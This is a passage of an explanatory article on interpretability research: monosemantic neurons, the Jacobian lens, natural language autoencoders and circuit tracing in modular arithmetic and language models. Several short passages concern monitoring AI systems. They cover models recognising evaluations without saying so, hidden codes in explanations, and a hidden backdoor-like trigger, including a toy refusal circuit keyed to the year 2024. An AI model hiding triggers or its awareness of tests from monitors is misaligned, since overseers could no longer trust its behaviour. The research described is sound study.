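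Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread the evidence that convinced it of superposition. Some of that evidence came from his own work with Chris Olah. In 2019 they found an image network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation. It responded to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

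Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he added later improvements to such networks, without changing its size or training data, he judged 99–100% of those neurons easy to interpret. When he made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

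He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron extends its role to neighbouring cases as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. But a determined interpreter can find some link between almost any two things, so watching a neuron during training, as Cammarata did, is a better test than looking for a link afterwards.

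Cammarata's headline figure is for neuron *poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In many current models, the activation is the product of two numbers, one of which works as a gate that is open or nearly shut, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when negative, so the two poles can serve different purposes. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and how weak an activation can be and still be included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in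 general.

### Two follow-up studies

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like K3, sends each token to a few of its many experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what activated each neuron and what its output was used for. They found that most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but they say some are genuinely polysemantic.

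AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and described them in English. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions. Given only a description, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It could also estimate the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fired strongly. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted these estimates, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

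Goodfire has a commercial stake in these findings because it sells interpretability tools to businesses. Latent Space, a technology podcast, put the company's value at $1.25 billion after a $150 million funding round. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire later in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's stake makes it important that Arora and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Transluce and at Stanford, had already found that neurons could be as sparse as SAE features.

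More support came from outside Goodfire on 23 November, in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire, and read the contributions with the J-lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

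This figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted the times a neuron wrote two concepts together, while Cammarata counted the jobs a pole has across many texts. The John neuron does well on Shone and Dunlap's count even though it helps recall two unrelated facts. Both results still suggest that the old tests exaggerated the disorder, because those tests covered only what came before the neuron fired.

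### Clean neurons and a crowded stream

A network could still have superposition even if every neuron were readable. Each neuron could respond to a single feature while the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, is full of overlapping features. Neurons can also respond to several features without any superposition. For example, two features that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) do not overlap, but both neurons respond to both features.

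*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes this middle position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons of a well-trained model that is using most of its capacity. If features overlapped everywhere, interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The stream also needs much more compression. In K3, about 250 million neurons write to a stream of 7,168 numbers, or some 35,000 neurons per number. Many of them may write similar things, but if even one in a thousand writes something distinct, their directions must overlap.

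Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, so it is compatible with this view. Dictionaries may also still be useful, because attention reads from the residual stream rather than from individual neurons. Finding out what an attention head responds to therefore still requires separating a vector that combines many features.

### What the percentages cover

The claim that a model hardly needs 92.2% of its activations depends partly on the model and partly on how the activations are counted. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Goodfire's own test model has one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not count. Counting it raised the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together, instead of layer by layer, lowered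 that share to 12%.

The share was even higher in models without experts. It fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept for each token rose.

| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
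| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading a description of each neuron, at ten seconds per description, would take a person 33 days nonstop. AI agents could read faster, but they would still have to turn the descriptions into an account short enough for a person to use.

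A 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds. On the Chinchilla curve above, going from 2.00 to 2.058 is like losing about two-thirds of the training compute. The figure for Qwen's model could be quite different, since it depends heavily on the starting loss and on the right curve for that model. Even so, neurons compare well with the SAEs of 2024. Inserting one of those SAEs at a single layer was like losing 90% or more of the training compute, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed activations in every layer. The comparison is uneven, though, because an SAE in the residual stream replaces everything that passes through that point, while removing weak neurons leaves the attention heads and the always-on expert unchanged.

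The 95% accuracy also comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test because most of that text has nothing to do with the neuron. A description that mentioned only the Bible would pick out many of the passages that activate the John neuron, but it would wrongly flag passages about Luke. Gao's standard of necessary and sufficient explanations would require testing on such related passages. High accuracy can also hide many false positives when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

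The simulation test is more demanding because it checks whether a description can replace the neuron while the model runs. But its result concerns the damage from switching off a neuron, and doesn't show what would happen if descriptions replaced all the neurons at once. Errors in one layer would then change what the next layer receives, the same difficulty Bushnaq raised about inserting SAEs at several layers.

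In practical tests, neurons have performed much as SAEs did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### From named parts to an explanation

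*Media Monitor* reports that some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic advance, while others objected sharply. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put our understanding of what happens inside the best models at under 0.01% and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much.

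Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because a model can be full of parts with recognisable functions while almost nothing is known about how they work together. Suppose neuron H outputs 1 on dangerous requests, neuron T outputs 1 when the year is 2024, and both output 0 otherwise. A later unit makes the model refuse if its input exceeds 0.5. That input is H in one network and H − T in another. The same descriptions of H and T are correct for both networks, but on a dangerous request in 2024, the first network refuses because the input is 1, and the second complies because the input is 1 − 1 = 0.

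In this example, anyone can find the difference by reading one weight. But in a real model, a neuron's effect passes through attention heads and later layers before it reaches the output, and K3's neurons form about 3 × 10¹⁶ pairs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons had something to do with the fact. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His strongest reply to the critics is that knowing the parts makes this question much easier to study, because researchers can experiment on the network directly, without first training a second network that misrepresents parts of the first.

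A neuron's description may also miss triggers that appear only in inputs nobody has tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because models can behave unexpectedly in new situations. Goodfire's descriptions do extend beyond the texts the agents started from, since inputs based on them activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This shows that the described trigger works, but the neuron could still have others.

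Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that is mainly about Colorado but occasionally about tornadoes. A description based only on the common cases would miss this rare second role. Cammarata says that models as large as K3 give results similar to those from Qwen3-32B. If the same 2–4% of K3's roughly 500 million neuron poles are not yet understood, that is 10 to 20 million poles, not counting any rare roles among the rest.

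## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Describing the parts of a large model one by one yields millions of descriptions, most of which are irrelevant to any given prompt. Another approach takes a single activation vector, usually the residual stream at one position in one layer, and tries to put its contents into words. Researchers at Anthropic published the two main methods in 2026. The Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons, produces a ranked list of words. Natural language autoencoders produce a few paragraphs of English.

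### The logit lens

The Jacobian lens builds on an older and simpler tool. To get its token scores, a transformer rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies these last steps to a vector *h* from an earlier layer and skips all the layers in between:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(W_U norm(*h*))

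*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. To continue "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the model needs to identify the animal as a spider. Around layer 15, the lens gives words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network, but *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the readouts as unreliable in early layers and useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it can therefore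 miss intermediate steps. On a question that the model answers with "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gives "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers, and "Mars" never ranks first.

### Averaging over contexts

Gurnee and colleagues replace the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect. If someone slightly changes one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, the numbers in the final layer change too, both at that position and at later positions *t*′. A Jacobian is a table of these rates of change, with one entry for every pair of numbers. It is the gradient used in attribution, computed for whole vectors at once. The lens has one such matrix per layer, averaged over 1,000 texts:

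J_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* over texts, positions *t* and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

Reading an activation then takes one extra multiplication:

Jacobian lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

The lens averages over many texts because a Jacobian from a single text mixes up what a concept is with what the model is using it for in that text. Suppose that strengthening the "spider" direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 in 10 of the 1,000 texts, which ask about legs, and raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 200 texts where a spider might come up. The Jacobian for a single text about legs would point to "eight". Over all the texts, "eight" gains an average of 0.03 and "spider" gains 0.1, so the lens gives "spider". On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens shows it.

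A word in the readout could still be a by-product that the model does not use. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They swapped the activation's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

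The Jacobian lens is sometimes only a modest improvement over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B by looking for words that are present inside the model but suppressed in its output. In the later middle layers, the Jacobian lens detected such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

### The J-space

At each layer, the lens provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combining enough of these directions could produce almost any activation, readable or not. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of vectors formed by adding at most *k* of the directions, each scaled by zero or a positive number. They usually set *k* to 25 or less, because in the middle layers adding more than about 25 directions typically improved the fit no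 more than adding random ones.

The J-space never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions would explain. Variance doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge a component holds, and a component with little variance can have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 two-step questions. They represented each unstated middle step by averaging activations from related prompts, then split that average into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when they kept the change from spreading into the J-space.

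They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets, dropping well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

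### What the lens does not show

Some of the abilities that survived depend on information the lens can miss. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the number of characters in each line. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping one number's lens direction for another's did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared, and the same kind of swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count in both cases, but the count entered the J-space only when the model was asked for it.

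A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. Sonnet 4.5's readout included "Spanish" whether it was continuing a passage in Spanish or naming a famous author who wrote in it. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues, who take no position on whether models have subjective experience, report other limits of the lens. It has directions only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. They built an extension with about 12,700 whole words, but someone has to choose the words in advance, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps. The readout is also an unordered list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

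In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the lens cannot read them. Excluding features that trigger the next word, only about 15% of sparse autoencoder features line up with the J-space, even in the best layer. Many of the others do bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

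So the readable part is small but important for reasoning. A suspicious word in the readout is a good reason to investigate. Finding none is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a habit that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as the line breaks do. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous plan.

Someone also has to decide which words count as suspicious. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test on a model built to show whether models recognise evaluations without mentioning it. The researchers tried to use the readout just before the model's response to predict whether the model would output a certain marker. The score was how often a positive case ranked above a negative one, so guessing would get 0.5. Anthropic's version of the readout got a median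 of 0.531 on four benchmarks. A version with a longer word list got 0.717, though it was still near chance on one benchmark.

### Explanations scored by reconstruction

A paragraph can express relations that a list of words cannot. Training a model to write such paragraphs is difficult because nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions attached. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) work without such a set by checking whether a second model can recover the activation from the first model's description.

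Both models start as copies of the one under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* in place of one token of a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads *z* and outputs a vector *ĥ*(*z*). Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

This is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error with a piece of text in place of the list of features.

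At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because its input has never included an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore ask another Claude model to read passages and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor then train together. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights to reduce the reconstruction error. The verbaliser can't learn this way because it produces separate words, and the error has no gradient through the choice of words. Instead, it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. The reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. If four explanations of one activation lead to errors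 of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the explanation with an error of 0.3 becomes more probable and the one with an error of 0.5 becomes less probable. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The score was 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using the result also takes a lot of compute, since explaining every position of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would produce about five million tokens.

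### True themes and invented details

The explanations often contain false statements. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The rate of false claims did not change much as reconstruction improved.

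Anyone can check these claims against the input text, but the tool was built to produce claims about what the model is planning or believes, which can't be checked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of those by editing the explanations. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the poem ended with "mouse" or "house".

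That result is weaker than it looks, since adding a "mouse" direction might put a mouse into a poem even if the model had never planned a rabbit. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, even though the edit named no number. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

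### An autoencoder trained on falsehoods

Other researchers later tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on the guesses used in the first stage. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the instructions to Claude. In one version, Claude added the statement that Carthage must be destroyed to every guess. The verbaliser learned to repeat the statement, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

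In another version, they told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop in Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They then had another Claude model judge the trained verbalisers' claims on 1,000 new passages.

| First-stage guesses | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after |
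| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods ended up reconstructing almost as well as the one that started from ordinary guesses, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The share of plausible claims from the one that started from ordinary guesses fell by almost two-thirds as its reconstruction score rose.

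This can happen because the loss depends only on the final vector. If an autoencoder's explanations are all true, and the verbaliser is changed to swap the words "Peru" and "Portugal" while the reconstructor swaps them back, the loss stays the same but the claims about both countries become mostly false. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't restore the truth, because it pulls the verbaliser towards its first-stage guesses, whether those were true or false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can identify it as well as a true one.

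A few true fragments may also explain part of the score. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word seems to provide much of the information needed for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses, which describes the end of the passage, scored 0.67.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded that their objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. They recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and confirming anything important by other means, as Anthropic did when it used the tool in pre-release audits. In their own tests, deleting true claims from an explanation usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify single claims. They also looked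 for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, which lowered the scores only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but these tests would not catch the swap of Peru and Portugal, because it survives translation.

The Qwen experiment used a small model and little training data. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced true claims far more often, even though its reconstruction score was lower (about 0.61, against 0.70 for Qwen), so the score is a poor guide to which autoencoder is more accurate.

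One possible remedy is to use a reconstructor that did not train alongside the verbaliser and so could not have learned a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the two kinds of reconstructor and judges explanations claim by claim. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they extended their lens to write short phrases. They trained the reconstructor first and then froze it, which they suspect reduces made-up content. The extended lens explained only 31% of the variance, by a somewhat different measure.

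Some of what a model represents may have no verbal form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot put into words, although other tools can detect the trigger in its activations. Even a true explanation of one activation describes only what is present at that point in the network, not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers will do with it.

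## How far can the steps of a computation be traced?

To follow a computation from prompt to answer, researchers need to know what each activation contains and how it leads to the next. They call the parts and connections that carry out a particular computation a *circuit*. They have come closest to fully explaining a circuit in the clock-arithmetic network, a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours.

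### Adding on a clock

The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the network stores the cosine and sine of each angle:

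9 → (cos 270°, sin 270°) = (0, −1)

5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points using the standard identities for adding angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, as it should be. To turn it into an answer, the last matrices give every possible answer *c* a score:

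score(*c*) = cos(A + B) cos(30°*c*) + sin(A + B) sin(30°*c*) = cos(30° × (9 + 5 − *c*))

The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is small, and on a 113-hour clock it would be less than 0.002. The real network widens the lead by using hands that turn at five different speeds. Suppose the 12-hour clock also has a hand that moves 150 degrees per hour. With that hand, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the scores from both hands are added, the right answer, 2, totals 2 and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

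Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Such a full account was possible partly because there are only 12,769 possible inputs (113 × 113), so the researchers could run them all. The task also has an exact mathematical solution, which they could recognise when they found it. The network first memorised its examples and then developed the clock method. Because training penalised large weights, the memorised answers then disappeared, leaving little else to explain. A language model has far too many inputs to check, no formula for the right answer, and a vast number of memorised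 facts that its answers depend on.

### Another way to add

We can't infer how one network adds from how another does. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and found that some use a different method, which they call Pizza. The clock method requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention can help to do. When the researchers fixed the attention to treat both numbers equally, the network instead averaged the points representing them.

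On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 2. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, because they average to the centre, which has no angle. The network compensates by using several circles on which different pairs are opposite. In one of the networks, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

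When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in that network, the clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in its output scores, while the pizza formula accounted for over 99%. Someone who knew only the clock method might have accepted 75% as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise.

Neither account explained how the MLP's neurons turn its inputs into its outputs. Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the MLP and what came out, while Zhong and colleagues had checked the doubling of the angle by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for Pizza networks, almost two years after the original result. They showed that each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and that the total area is close to the score the network needs. This explanation holds for all inputs and doesn't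 depend on running each one.

The right mathematics can also make sense of a computation that looked impossible to read. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed to use every possible speed at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from analysing multiplication with tools made for addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Relabelling the numbers by their exponents showed that the network was adding on a clock. This is encouraging for people who think complete understanding is possible, but the analysis relied on knowing about exponents on a clock, and nobody has comparable mathematics for most of what a language model does.

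### Patching one run into another

In language models, researchers usually start by finding which parts affect an answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines *activation patching* as overwriting some of a model's activations with those it computed on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer.

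Activation patching can miss parts of a network that work together. If the answer changes only when two activations change at once, patching them one at a time has no effect, and both look irrelevant. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that, in idealised networks, patching one place at a time cannot detect some interactions.

The best-known circuit found with such methods is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and about 124 million weights. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output, using a version of patching that changes only what one head sends to another.

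Wang and colleagues found that heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and record that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", other heads read this record and make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. The full circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a text position. When they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, the model kept 87% of the gap between its scores for "Mary" and "John".

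Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit that, if the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well would make it prefer "John" more often. With the added repetition, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

They also found that the circuit was incomplete. When they switched off all the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because eight other heads copied it instead. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. The worst sets produced a difference almost as large as the score gap they were trying to explain. They did not study the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are switched off. After a long investigation of one kind of sentence in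 a small model, they could explain most of the behaviour but not all.

### Building an attribution graph

An attention head does many unrelated jobs in different texts, so a circuit made of whole heads is a coarse description. Finding such a circuit also takes a new investigation for each task. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that uses smaller parts and works on any prompt. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token.

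They begin by training a *transcoder*. This is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that receives what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, instead of reproducing its own input. It therefore stands in for the MLP's computation. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream *x* at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output *y* at that layer and every later one:

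*a*_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ *x*_ℓ)

*ŷ*_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ *a*₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ *a*₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ *a*_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The list *a*_ℓ contains the activation of each feature at layer ℓ, and *ŷ*_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error and penalises active features.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven features, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the idea of Copenhagen over several layers, the graph does not show this.

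Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*, which keeps the original attention layers. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so its answers often differ from the original model's. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction as an *error node*. They also freeze the attention pattern (how much weight each position gives to the others) and the scaling factors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run.

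With these corrections, the output matches the original exactly. The match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The researchers can now calculate influences with simple arithmetic. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

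Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm prunes the ones that matter least to the output, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

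A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

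In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

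Such tests are rougher than the graphs, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, by large amounts, and chose the range of layers that gave the biggest effect. Predictions can also fail in detail. Given "36+59=", Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum on one path and works out its last digit on another. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 6 + 6 and an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

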